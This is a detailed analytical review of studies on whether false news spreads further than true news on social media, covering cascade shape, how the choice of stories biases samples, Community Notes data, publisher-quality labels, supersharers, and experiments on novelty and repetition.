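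A separate baseline is a weaker control than matching. It removes average differences between small and large cascades, but the largest false cascades, which have no true counterparts, still influence the estimated effect of depth. Depth is also calculated from the inferred trees. The two analyses may still be compatible, because Juul and Ugander said that size explained almost all of the difference in shape, and a regression on so many reposts could detect a small remainder.

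### Why other researchers could recognise misleading articles by their networks

A study of different data seems to contradict Juul and Ugander directly. In *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information*, Pierri, Piccardi and Ceri (2020) trained software to tell misleading articles from mainstream ones using only the network of people who had tweeted about them. They collected 5,775 networks for misleading articles and 6,978 for mainstream ones from early 2019, each with at least 50 tweets. Given a random article of each kind, the software ranked the misleading one as more suspicious 75 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the software used and the size of the networks. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

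Much of the disagreement arises because the studies analyzed different kinds of networks. Juul and Ugander studied single cascades. Pierri and colleagues built one network for each article by merging every cascade that linked to it, and they connected users who had replied to or mentioned one another as well as those who had reposted. For networks of 100 to 999 users, they list the three most informative features as the number of separate pieces in the network, the size of the largest piece, and clustering, which is the tendency of a user's contacts to be connected to each other. A single cascade is always one piece, so its largest piece is the whole cascade, and its clustering is always zero because a tree contains no triangles. These three features therefore can't show a difference in shape between two cascades of equal size.

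The number of pieces roughly equals the number of separate cascades. The study's totals work out at about 57 cascades per mainstream article and 36 per misleading one. False and true rumours in the 2018 data had almost the same number, so the difference in 2019 probably reflects the publishers. Pierri and colleagues attribute it to the larger audiences of traditional outlets.

They also labelled articles by source, and their list of more than 100 misleading websites included satire and clickbait sites as well as Breitbart. About 74 per cent of the misleading networks came from right-leaning sources, compared with 19 per cent of the mainstream ones, so the software might have learned to recognise conservative readers. To test this, the researchers trained it on left-leaning sources alone, then on right-leaning sources alone, and each time it still did better than chance on the full set. Politics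 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. But they did not test whether the software could separate misleading articles from accurate ones published by small outlets, so it may only be recognising the audiences of fringe websites.

Size explains less of the disagreement. The researchers sorted their networks into only three size groups: under 100 users, 100 to 999, and 1,000 or more. One network in the middle group could be almost ten times as large as another, so the classifiers could still have used total size as a clue. But if size had been the main clue, sorting should have lowered accuracy in every group, because it narrows the range of sizes. One classifier's accuracy score fell only in the smallest group, from 0.71 for all networks together to 0.65. It rose to 0.74 in the middle group and 0.85 in the largest, though the largest group had just 431 networks, so its score is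 uncertain.

The study shows that the audiences of misleading and mainstream websites behave differently on Twitter. In networks of more than 100 users, people who shared misleading articles replied to and mentioned one another more, while mainstream articles spread more by broadcast. The audiences can differ in this way even if a false claim and a true claim of equal reach spread in the same pattern.

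### Slowing the spread

In Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), Ugander argues that targeting particular patterns of spread would be ineffective because it would slow true and false news equally. Showing large accounts' posts to fewer people could help if false news relied more on broadcasts than true news does, and attaching warnings to stories that had been reshared many times in succession could help if it relied more on long chains. He recommends making false stories less infectious instead, for example by prompting people to think about accuracy before they share, or by teaching them to recognise dubious sources.

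A modest reduction in infectiousness could be worthwhile, because in the branching process cutting μ by a tenth reduces the average size of a cascade by 36 per cent if μ starts at 0.85, and by 66 per cent if it starts at 0.95. However, any such measure has to work mainly on false stories, or it will reduce the spread of accurate news in the same way.

Ugander's claim that a warning on long chains would affect true and false news equally is right only for cascades of the same size. In the 2018 data, no true cascade was more than 12 reposts deep and some false ones were twice as deep, so a warning on chains longer than 12 would have appeared only on false stories. But a warning on every cascade of more than 1,649 users would also have caught only false stories, and a platform can count users without guessing who reposted from whom. Neither rule would work as well outside a sample of fact-checked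 rumours, because most popular posts are not false news.

Pierri and colleagues hope that network shape will help platforms find misleading articles without reading them. But their software was least accurate for networks of fewer than 100 users, and they observed each article for at least a week, by which time much of the spread may be over. False alarms would also be a problem. If 5 per cent of articles were misleading, and the software flagged three-quarters of those and a quarter of the rest, then out of 1,000 articles it would flag about 38 misleading ones and 238 others, so only about one flag in seven would be right. A platform could use such flags to decide which articles a person should check first, but it could not safely demote articles based on the flags alone.

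## How the choice of stories and platforms changes the result

Nearly all the results so far come from rumours that fact-checkers chose to investigate. Fact-checkers look for claims that are already spreading or in dispute, and most of what they check is false. PolitiFact, for example, gave its top rating of "True" to only 3.6 per cent of the 635 statements that it checked and tweeted about between November 2020 and May 2021. If fact-checkers pick true stories for different reasons from false ones, one group can be more popular than the other even if truth has no effect on sharing.

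### How selection can create a gap or reverse it

Suppose people share 1,000 false stories and 1,000 true ones equally often. In each group, 100 stories go viral and get 1,000 shares each, and the other 900 get 10 shares each. The average is 109 shares in both groups.

Suppose fact-checkers investigate half of the viral false stories, because those seem urgent, and 5 per cent of other false stories. They investigate only the true stories that sound doubtful, which make up 5 per cent of true stories, whether viral or not. Anyone who studied only the checked stories would find that false ones got nearly five times as many shares as true ones.

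Now suppose volunteers check the stories. They choose false stories in the same way, but they confirm a true story mainly when it is already famous, so they cover half of the viral true stories and 1 per cent of the quiet ones. In their sample, false stories get 37 per cent fewer shares than true ones.

| | Viral stories | Quiet stories | Average shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false stories | 100 | 900 | 109 |
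| All true stories | 100 | 900 | 109 |
| False stories that someone checked | 50 | 45 | 531 |
| True stories checked because they sounded doubtful | 5 | 45 | 109 |
| True stories checked because they were famous | 50 | 9 | 849 |

Real samples also leave out most ordinary true news. Millions of people share election results and football scores, but hardly anyone asks Snopes to confirm them. The true stories in the 2018 data were ones that somebody had doubted, such as the story about Trump's plane and the sick child. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) calls the true claims in such studies a "highly selective sample" of accurate information.

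The 2018 data count against the simplest version of the selection objection, that fact-checkers picked false rumours for their popularity and true ones for some other reason. If they had, more people should have started the false rumours on Twitter, but the two kinds had almost equal numbers of cascades. The gap in the student-checked sample also counts against this explanation. However, fact-checkers could still have noticed false rumours because of their reposts, and neither finding addresses the ordinary news missing from the data.

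### When Twitter's users chose what to check

In January 2021 Twitter began a pilot of Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes. Volunteers in the United States could attach a short note to any tweet and mark the tweet as misleading or not misleading. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, collected all the notes written up to the end of February 2022, which came from 3,257 people. They used the earliest note on each tweet, which gave them 14,384 misleading tweets and 872 that were not misleading. Hardly anyone outside the pilot saw the notes, so they probably had little effect on how the tweets spread.

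The misleading tweets averaged 1,478 retweets and the others 2,478. (These averages should be treated with some caution, because they imply about 23 million retweets in all, while the paper gives a total of 29.45 million.) The researchers compared similar tweets using a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely. It controlled for the number of followers the tweet's author had, the number of accounts the author followed, the account's age, whether Twitter had verified it, how positive the wording was, the month of the tweet and the delay before the note. The coefficient for a misleading tweet was −0.456, which means that misleading tweets got 36.6 per cent fewer retweets than comparable tweets that were not misleading (e^−0.456 = 0.634). The standard error in the supplement gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 28 to 45 per cent fewer.

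The researchers found a deficit in every check they ran, but its size varied. It fell to 24 per cent when they excluded the 1 per cent of tweets with the most retweets. It rose to 47 per cent when they settled disagreements between notes by majority vote, and to 57 per cent when they counted every note separately.

"Misleading" is also a broader label than "false". Volunteers could tick several reasons for calling a tweet misleading, and they ticked "factual error" for 62 per cent of the misleading tweets, missing context for 61 per cent and an unverified claim presented as fact for 50 per cent. Contrary to the overall result, two rarer kinds of misleading tweet were associated with more retweets, manipulated media with 59 per cent more and satire with 51 per cent more. Satire's advantage largely disappeared when the most popular tweets were excluded.

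Most labels depend on one volunteer's opinion. The researchers asked seven people to review 300 of the notes, and the typical reviewer agreed at least somewhat with 73 per cent of them. But the reviewers read each note alongside the tweet, so their answers show whether the notes were convincing, which is not quite the same as whether they were right.

### What crowds and experts choose

Drolsbach and Pröllochs suspected that their result differed from the 2018 one because volunteers and professional fact-checkers choose different things to check. They compared the accounts behind the tweets in the two datasets and found that those in the Birdwatch sample had about 40 times as many followers on average and were about twice as old. Twitter had verified 49 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent in the 2018 data.

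The results differ partly because the tweets were selected differently. Birdwatch volunteers pick individual tweets, usually ones prominent enough for them to have seen. The 2018 data start from claims chosen by professional fact-checkers and include all the tweets found to make each claim, even those that nobody reposted. The average accurate tweet in the Birdwatch sample had more retweets than the largest true cascade in the 2018 data had users. The two samples therefore come from very different parts of Twitter, and the Birdwatch result can't show whether an ordinary false tweet spreads more than an ordinary true one.

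Volunteers also seem to have had different reasons for writing the two kinds of note. They had an obvious motive to flag a misleading tweet, but only about one note in 17 defended an accurate one. Drolsbach and Pröllochs suggest that volunteers tended to vouch for accurate tweets from influential accounts, as in the example above. Their paper reports the follower counts inconsistently. In one passage, accounts that posted misleading tweets had 41 per cent fewer followers than accounts that posted accurate ones, and in another they had 68 per cent more. Only the first figure fits the argument, and the second looks like the same comparison reversed.

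Follower counts cannot fully explain the result, because the regression controls for them. Volunteers might have defended tweets that were popular for reasons the model leaves out, such as their topic, or accurate tweets from prominent accounts might really attract more retweets than misleading ones. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers do not claim that the crowd's choices represent misinformation on Twitter any better than the experts' do.

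More recent Birdwatch data would not settle the matter, because the notes now affect how far posts spread. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) followed 237,180 cascades and estimated that showing users a note cut a misleading post's later spread by 61 per cent on average. A simple comparison of misleading and accurate posts on X today would therefore mix the appeal of the posts with the effect of the notes.

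### Which misleading posts spread most

Birdwatch volunteers also recorded whether they thought a misleading tweet was easy to believe and whether it could do considerable harm. In a separate analysis of 13,732 misleading tweets, *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) found that those rated believable got 217 per cent more retweets, with similar controls for the author and the wording, while those rated harmful got 41 per cent fewer. The two effects were independent, so the most retweeted misleading tweets tended to be believable and fairly harmless.

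Volunteers rated 94 per cent of the tweets believable, so the estimate for believability relies on the small group that remained. Other people only weakly shared the volunteers' judgements. When seven people rated 150 of the tweets from 1 to 5, those the volunteers had rated believable averaged 3.61 and the others 3.25. Popularity could also have influenced the volunteers' ratings, since a volunteer who saw that thousands of people had retweeted a claim might have concluded that it was easy to believe.

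Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that harmful falsehoods were shared less than other falsehoods. If that result is right, it affects how to interpret the 2018 study. Professional fact-checkers tend to look for claims that worry them, so a sample drawn from their work would include more of the less popular falsehoods. This would make the gap between false and true stories look smaller. Selection can bias the result in either direction, and several kinds of selection can operate at once.

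### False stories compared with their debunks

Another way to choose the accurate items is to pair each false story with the article that corrects it. Gaumont, Panahi and Chavalarias (2018), in *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks*, did this with almost 60 million tweets from the 11 months before the French presidential election of 2017. Le Monde had listed web pages that repeated 179 false stories, such as a claim that Saudi Arabia had paid for more than 30 per cent of Emmanuel Macron's campaign, and its journalists had written a debunk of each story. The labels therefore apply to claims, and the measure is how many times people shared each story or debunk in the collected tweets. False stories averaged 27.3 shares and debunks averaged 7.1.

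The researchers call this comparable to the 2018 result, but a debunk is a poor substitute for a true story because it usually appears after the false claim and is about that claim. The count also favoured the false stories, because it combined all the listed pages that told the same story but included only Le Monde's own debunks. Other newspapers may have published corrections that people shared more.

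The format of a debunk may reduce sharing too. *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation*, an experiment in four countries, found that people engaged more with fact-checks that confirmed the accurate version of a claim than with ones that refuted the false version. If the same was true in France, some of the gap between 27.3 and 7.1 came from the way Le Monde presented the truth.

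The larger collection of tweets in *Anatomy of an online misinformation network* has a similar limitation. Only 5.8 per cent of the tweets linked to fact-checks, about one for every 17 that linked to misinformation. This is a total, so people may have shared each fact-check less, or there may have been fewer fact-checks to share.

The French data also show that share counts do not measure reach, because false stories got more shares than debunks but stayed within a narrower part of the electorate. Gaumont and colleagues grouped accounts into political communities according to who retweeted whom. False stories reached 3.8 communities on average, compared with 7.7 for debunks and 13.5 for political links in general. Supporters of two candidates, François Fillon and Marine Le Pen, accounted for 73 per cent of the shares of false stories.

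### Labelling publishers instead of claims

Researchers can avoid fact-checkers' choice of stories, and include ordinary news, by giving every link a source-level label based on its publisher's reputation.

*The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to posts about the coronavirus from January and early February 2020, with publisher ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. On Gab, a lightly moderated network with a far-right audience, posts linking to questionable publishers got on average 3.9 times as many reactions as posts linking to reliable ones. The ratio was 0.97 on Twitter, 0.55 on Reddit and 0.35 on YouTube.

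Cinelli and colleagues also concluded that questionable and reliable information did not differ significantly in how it spread. They meant that the two totals grew in step over time on each platform, which can happen even when one is several times larger than the other. Their results may also be specific to the pandemic's first weeks. *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19 are less likely to spread misinformation*, an analysis of hundreds of millions of posts, reached that conclusion by comparing them with posts on other health topics.

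The widest recent comparison found a more uniform pattern, with links to lower-quality news sites getting more engagement on all seven platforms studied. Mosleh and colleagues collected 10.97 million posts with links to news sites, most of them from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They counted each post's reshares and likes, and measured site quality with a set of expert ratings that scored 11,520 sites from 0 to 1. They compared posts by the same user, so differences in followers or writing talent between users could not produce the result. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7 per cent more engagement than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites.

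Both results can be correct, because averages across a platform depend on who posts which links. Suppose Ana, who has a large following, averages 100 reactions to a reliable link and 107 to an unreliable one, while Ben averages 10 and 10.7. Ana posts 90 reliable links and 10 unreliable ones, and Ben does the opposite. Each gets 7 per cent more reactions to unreliable links, yet across both users the average reliable link gets 91 reactions and the average unreliable one about 20. The ratios for YouTube and Reddit may partly reflect the large audiences of people who post reliable news. The within-user figure is better evidence of the links' appeal, although it depends only on people who post links of varying quality.

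Mosleh and colleagues found the pattern on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, so ranking algorithms can't be the only cause. They suggest that users may prefer novel, negative or moralising content, but did not test this. Falsehood may also matter less than the headline result suggests, because the gap came mainly from weak engagement with a few famous outlets, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Reuters, rather than from unusually high engagement with unreliable sites. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for paywalls.

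X was the only platform in the study that provided view counts. Low-quality links there also got more views, but the relationship was only a fifth as strong as for engagement, so extra likes and reshares did not bring a proportional increase in views. The study could not include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, where the pattern might be different.

### Why false news can win per post and still be rare

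Mosleh and colleagues found that low-quality links got more engagement per post, but high-quality news got far more in total because people posted much more of it. The effect of a per-post advantage on total engagement depends on its size and on how common unreliable posts are. If 7 of every 100 political links lead to unreliable sites, and each of those gets 7 per cent more engagement than a reliable link, unreliable sites receive about 7.5 per cent of all engagement. If each got five times as much engagement as a reliable link, a ratio like that between the average cascade sizes from 2018, the share would be 27 per cent.

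The starting figure of 7 per cent is realistic for political news during an American election. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied 664,391 registered US voters from August to November 2020. They labelled websites rather than claims and counted links to political news. On an average day, 7.0 per cent of the political news links these voters shared went to fake news sites. 2,107 people, 0.3 per cent of the group, shared 80 per cent of the fake news links. Sharing of other political news was less concentrated, with 11,199 people, or 1.7 per cent, sharing 80 per cent of it.

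The researchers call these 2,107 people supersharers. Their average age was 58, and 59 per cent were women. At most about 7 per cent were bots. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets. Supersharers shared about 16 political links a day, fewer than three of them to fake news sites.

Most voters did not follow a supersharer, which helps to explain why fake news was less common in what people could see than in what the group shared. On average, 1.66 per cent of the political links posted by the accounts a voter followed led to fake news sites. For the 5.2 per cent of voters who followed a supersharer, the figure was 4.11 per cent. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated these figures from a 10 per cent sample of tweets. They could not tell which tweets people read, and they left out posts that Twitter recommended from other accounts.

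If novelty or emotion made false stories more attractive to everyone, that alone would not explain why so few people did most of the sharing. Novelty and emotion could still play a part, since supersharers might respond to them more strongly or retweet far more of everything. But share totals can reflect the habits of a few thousand people more than those of the typical reader.

Counts of checked falsehoods give even lower figures. The French researchers found 4,888 shares of the listed false stories among almost 60 million tweets, or about 0.008 per cent (their paper prints 0.081 per cent, which is ten times too high). Gaumont and colleagues also point out that the 2018 study found only 4.5 million shares in ten years, although people were sending an estimated 500 million tweets a day by the end of that period. Both counts exclude falsehoods that nobody checked, so they are lower limits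 on how common false news is.

Rarity is also a poor guide to harm, because content that fact-checkers haven't flagged can mislead more people. A news release on EurekAlert! describes a study by Allen and colleagues of 13,206 links about vaccines on Facebook. They estimated that unflagged material increased Americans' reluctance to get vaccinated 46 times as much as material flagged as misinformation. Nearly 55 million people viewed one of the unflagged stories. A study that includes only fact-checked falsehoods would leave out the content with the larger estimated effect.

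### The comparisons side by side

The direction of the gap changes with the way researchers choose accurate items, the unit they label and the quantity they count.

| Study | Sample | Label | Measure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friggeri and colleagues | Rumours on Facebook, 2013 | Claims, by Snopes | Shares per upload | True higher (163 v. 108) |
| Vosoughi and colleagues | 2,448 rumours on Twitter, 2006–2017 | Claims, by six fact-checking sites | Users per cascade | False higher |
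| Drolsbach and Pröllochs | 15,256 tweets in the Birdwatch pilot, 2021–2022 | Tweets, by volunteers | Retweets per tweet | Misleading 36.6% lower |
| Gaumont and colleagues | 179 false stories and 179 debunks, France, 2016–2017 | Claims, by Le Monde | Total shares per story | False higher than debunks (27.3 v. 7.1) |
| Cinelli and colleagues | Coronavirus posts on several platforms, early 2020 | Publishers | Reactions per post | Questionable higher on Gab, about equal on Twitter, lower on Reddit and YouTube |
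| Mosleh and colleagues | 10.97 million posts on seven platforms, mostly January 2024 | Publishers | Reshares and likes per post, within each user | Lowest quality about 7% higher |
| Mosleh and colleagues | The same posts | Publishers | Total reshares and likes | High quality far higher |
| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues | 664,391 US voters on Twitter, 2020 | Publishers | Proportion of all political links shared | Fake news sites far lower (7.0%) |

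## Novelty: how it was measured and whether it makes people share

Vosoughi and colleagues gave two reasons why people might share new information more. The first comes from information theory, in which a less likely message carries more information. A message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a coin toss carries one bit and news of a one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten. New information also changes people's picture of the world, so it should help them more with decisions. The second reason is status, since someone who passes on a story first seems to be "in the know".

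Both reasons could favour false stories, because someone who invents a story can make it as unlikely as they want, while a reporter is limited to what happened. But an unlikely message improves a decision only if it is true. A false report that a bank has failed carries many bits of information, yet a customer who acts on it is worse off. The first argument therefore works only if people respond to how unlikely a story is before they judge whether to believe it. The status argument applies even when the story is false, at least until someone exposes it.

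### Novelty and surprise

Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* that even new evidence for something people already believe rarely surprises them.

Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian surprise attracts human attention*, measure surprise by how far a message changes a person's beliefs. If P(h) is the probability that someone gives to a belief h beforehand, and P(h | m) the probability after message m, the surprise is

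S = Σₕ P(h | m) log₂ [P(h | m) / P(h)]

Suppose Ana is 90 per cent sure that her mayor is honest. If an audit finds nothing wrong and makes her 95 per cent sure, the formula gives a surprise of 0.02 bits. If she instead reads that the mayor took a bribe and her confidence falls to 50 per cent, the surprise is 0.74 bits, about thirty times as much, although both messages are equally new to her. If she dismisses the bribery report and remains 90 per cent sure, the surprise is zero, even if the headline startled her. People startled by a claim they don't believe probably still report surprise when researchers ask, so survey ratings and the formula can disagree.

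Vosoughi and colleagues treated novelty and surprise as nearly the same thing. They cited Itti and Baldi's paper on surprise as evidence that novelty attracts attention.

### The 2018 test

To measure novelty, Vosoughi and colleagues randomly selected 4,769 users who had retweeted a rumour, 3,870 of them a false one and 899 a true one. They then sampled about five tweets per user, 24,577 in total, that the users could have seen from accounts they followed in the 60 days before their retweet.

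The researchers then turned each tweet into a list of numbers using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They trained it on 10 million English-language tweets and set it to find 200 topics. The trained model describes any tweet as a mixture of those topics, for example 70 per cent one and 30 per cent another.

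For each user, the researchers compared the mixture in the rumour, P, with the mixture in the earlier tweets, Q. One measure, information uniqueness, is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Another uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This gives a different answer if P and Q change places, so the researchers averaged D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P). The third measure is the Bhattacharyya distance:

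BD(P, Q) = −ln Σᵢ √(PᵢQᵢ)

All three are zero when the mixtures are identical and grow as they diverge. A model with only three topics is enough to show how they behave:

| | Politics | Sport | Health | Information uniqueness | Kullback-Leibler (averaged) | Bhattacharyya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets Ana had seen | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | | | |
| Rumour about a senator | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
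| Rumour about a cancer cure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.36 |

For the cancer cure rumour, D(P‖Q) is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1), or 1.37. The reverse divergence is 1.20, and the average is 1.29. The Bhattacharyya distance is −ln(√0.06 + √0.03 + √0.08), which is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. Health makes up most of the rumour and very little of what Ana had seen, so it scores as far more novel than the rumour about the senator on every measure.

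False rumours scored higher than true ones on all three measures. The main paper reports a Kolmogorov-Smirnov D of 0.457 for information uniqueness, 0.433 for Kullback-Leibler divergence and 0.415 for Bhattacharyya distance. These gaps are large compared with the D of 0.134 for cascade size, and with this many users a D of about 0.05 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. The agreement between the three measures adds little evidence, however, because the researchers calculated them all from the same pairs of topic mixtures.

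### What the test leaves out

The measures compare the topics of tweets rather than their claims. A tweet that says a vaccine prevents measles and one that says it causes autism could have the same mixture of topics, and would then count as equally novel to the same reader. By these measures, a decades-old hoax about sharks is highly novel to someone who follows only political accounts, while an astonishing turn in a political scandal is hardly novel.

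The gap could therefore come from the subjects of the rumours. If false rumours were more often about subjects these users seldom read about, they would score higher even if true and false rumours on the same subject were equally novel. Vosoughi and colleagues did not report novelty separately for each subject. It is also not obvious that unfamiliar subjects help a story spread, since politics was the largest subject in their data and false political stories spread the most.

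Five tweets are also a very small sample of what someone has read. A user whose accounts together post 100 tweets a day could have seen 6,000 in 60 days. Even if Ana had already seen ten tweets about the cancer cure, the sample would probably include none of them, and it would exclude anything she read more than 60 days earlier.

The researchers checked the topic model against a second program, which grouped tweets by meaning, and reported a correlation of 0.63 between the two sets of groups. This figure is hard to interpret because they used Pearson's correlation, which is for quantities, and the numbers attached to topics and groups are only names. The check also tested whether tweets on one topic resemble one another, not whether users found the rumours new.

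The test's largest limitation is that everyone in the sample had retweeted a rumour, so it could not compare rumours people shared with rumours they saw and ignored. Vosoughi and colleagues wrote that novel information is more likely to be retweeted, though in the same sentence they declined to claim that novelty causes retweets or is the only reason false rumours spread more. They reported no direct test of whether novel information is more likely to be retweeted. Their evidence is only that false rumours were more novel and also spread more.

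### Whether people retweet newer information

Goebel and colleagues tested whether novelty is linked to sharing on Twitter. They collected 223 tweets about political events from outlets with little partisan slant, such as Reuters and the Associated Press. Since Twitter does not reveal which tweets a person has seen, they used time as a stand-in for novelty, assuming that the first tweet about an event would be newer to readers than one posted hours later. In their model, a delay of one standard deviation was associated with about 97 per cent fewer retweets (a coefficient of −3.44).

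The size of that effect is less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests. The researchers used a Poisson model, which assumes that counts vary only about as much as they would by chance, but the real counts averaged 340 with a standard deviation of 1,022. Early tweets also do well for reasons other than novelty. Twitter promotes recent posts, and people may want to join a conversation while it is going on.

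*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* found a similar decline. Users retweeted early tweets supporting an unverified rumour the most, and retweets of supporting tweets fell sharply once the truth was known. This happened with true rumours as well as false ones, so disbelief can't fully explain it. The rumours may no longer have been new, or people may have lost interest once there was nothing left to find out. Early tweets supporting rumours that turned out to be true got more retweets than those supporting false ones, the opposite of what the 2018 study would suggest.

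Earlier research is also mixed. Goebel and colleagues cite evidence that people shared anti-smoking messages more when the arguments were novel, and that new information about COVID-19 spread faster than familiar information. But they also cite a study of health news in which novel articles were shared more by email and familiar ones more on social media.

### Sharing what fits existing beliefs

Goebel and colleagues also looked at who retweeted political tweets. They estimated each person's politics, from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), based on which members of Congress the person followed. In one set of 43 tweets, people who retweeted liberal tweets averaged 0.29 and people who retweeted conservative tweets averaged 0.36. In a second set of 64 tweets, the averages were 0.26 and 0.38. People tended to retweet what suited their politics, though the two groups overlapped considerably.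 The data include no measure of surprise.

The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which they created the beliefs themselves. In the first, 226 students played an editor's assistant at a news organisation. They read an interview with a fire chief, who argued either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Five of the seven pieces of evidence in the interview supported the chief's view. Each student then read a reporter's update with two more pieces of evidence, which supported the chief for some students and contradicted him for others. Independently of that, the evidence was either new or repeated from the interview. The students rated how novel and surprising it was and chose what to send to the editor. The second experiment did the same with 301 online workers and a different question, whether an unnamed country should join the European Union.

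People found evidence that fitted their new belief less surprising, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second. (The paper gives coefficients of −0.61 and −0.70, but the standard errors make sense only if the researchers coded the two conditions as −1 and +1, in which case the full difference is twice the coefficient.) People were nevertheless more likely to send this less surprising evidence to the editor. New evidence had no detectable advantage over repeated evidence:

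| Odds ratio for sharing more of the update | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence fits the person's belief | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Evidence is new to the person | 0.99 | 0.91 |

If the same coding applies here, the full contrast is the square of each ratio, so evidence that fitted a person's belief had about 2.2 times the odds in the first experiment and 2.1 times in the second.

The result for novelty is weak because people largely failed to notice it. Those who read new evidence rated it no more novel than those who read repeated evidence, so the experiments barely tested what people do when they recognise that something is new. The estimates are also imprecise. With the same adjustment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of new evidence runs from 42 per cent lower odds to 63 per cent higher in the first experiment, and from 48 per cent lower to 33 per cent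 higher in the second.

The task may also have favoured evidence that fitted the conclusion. The students were supposed to send what the editor needed to understand the conclusion from all the evidence, and an assistant might reasonably leave out a stray objection. They had no followers to impress, so the study could hardly test the status argument. Most people also sent most of what they had, an average of 1.41 of the two items in the first experiment and 1.49 in the second.

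Goebel and colleagues conclude that less surprise went with more sharing, the reverse of the prediction from information theory. This is fair for evidence that surprises people by contradicting what they believe. But the researchers varied how well the evidence fitted people's beliefs, not how surprising it was, and evidence can fit someone's beliefs and still surprise them. For example, a story that a disliked politician has done something worse than anyone imagined is shocking but fits what the reader already thinks. Many false political stories are like this, and the experiments included nothing similar.

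### Stories that would be interesting if they were true

A surprising story may appeal to people even when they doubt it. In *"If this account is true, it is most enormously wonderful"*, Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2022) studied how interesting a story would be if it were true, which they call interestingness-if-true. In three experiments, 904 people read true and fake news stories and rated how accurate each one was, how interesting it would be if true, and how likely they would be to share it.

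People were more willing to share stories they thought were accurate, and also stories they thought would be interesting if true. They rated the fake stories as less accurate than the true ones but more interesting if true, which helps explain why people share implausible news. Suppose people multiply how interesting a story would be if true by the chance that it is true. A story about a cure for cancer that rates 100 for interest and has a 10 per cent chance of being true scores 10. A story about a council budget report that rates 5 and is almost certainly accurate scores just under 5, so people would be more inclined to share the cancer story even though they think it is probably false.

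Yet the participants were more willing to share the true stories overall. The fake stories gained some advantage from being interesting, but their lower perceived accuracy outweighed it.

In *What Makes News Sharable on Social Media?*, Chen, Pennycook and Rand (2023) found the same two opposing effects in three studies with 3,492 participants. Their analysis of headline ratings produced separate factors for perceived accuracy and evocativeness. People were more willing to share headlines that seemed accurate, which were more often true, but also evocative headlines, which were more often false. Whether false news spreads more could then depend on how much people think about accuracy when they share, which may be less on a busy feed than in a survey that has just asked about it.

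### Familiar claims seem truer

The best experiments find that repetition slightly increases sharing, the opposite of what we would expect if novelty made people share. Psychologists have long known that people rate a statement as more accurate when they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this effect also influences sharing.

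They showed 160 people 30 health statements for six seconds each. The participants then rated 60 statements, those 30 and another 30 that were new to them, for accuracy and for how much they wanted to share them. Half of the statements were false. The ratings ran from 1 to 100:

| | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, true statements | 73.8 | 77.0 |
| Perceived accuracy, false statements | 39.6 | 44.0 |
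| Willingness to share, true statements | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Willingness to share, false statements | 25.8 | 27.8 |

Seeing a statement once before raised people's willingness to share it by about two points. A second experiment, with 100 people and general knowledge statements, gave a similar result. Because the researchers randomly chose which statements each person saw beforehand, the repetition must have caused the difference.

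Vellani and colleagues add that people shared repeated statements more because they believed them more. Once the analysis adjusted for perceived accuracy, repetition had no further effect on sharing. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the finding that repetition increases sharing, because the experiment manipulated repetition and not belief. About half of the participants also rated accuracy before deciding what to share, which may have made accuracy matter more to them than usual.

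These results don't contradict those of Goebel and colleagues. An experiment with a few hundred people, each in only one condition, can't reliably detect an effect of two points. The effect is also small compared with that of truth, since people rated true statements about 26 points higher for sharing than false ones. And the experiments used dry factual statements, whereas repetition may make people much less willing to share a joke or a piece of gossip, even if it has little effect on their willingness to share a fact about diet.

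Repetition raised sharing by the same amount for true and false statements, so it could give false news an advantage only if people see false claims more often than true ones.

### Rumours that come back

There is some evidence that false rumours come back more often than true ones. Shin and colleagues (2018) followed 17 rumours on Twitter around the American election of 2012. *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity* (Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger, 2025) reports that 11 of the 13 false rumours came back after they had first died down, and none of the four true ones did. If truth made no difference, a split this extreme would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The busiest day accounted for about 50 per cent of the tweets about a true rumour, compared with 19 per cent for a false one. But four true rumours from one election,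 most of them about Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, are too few to represent true news.

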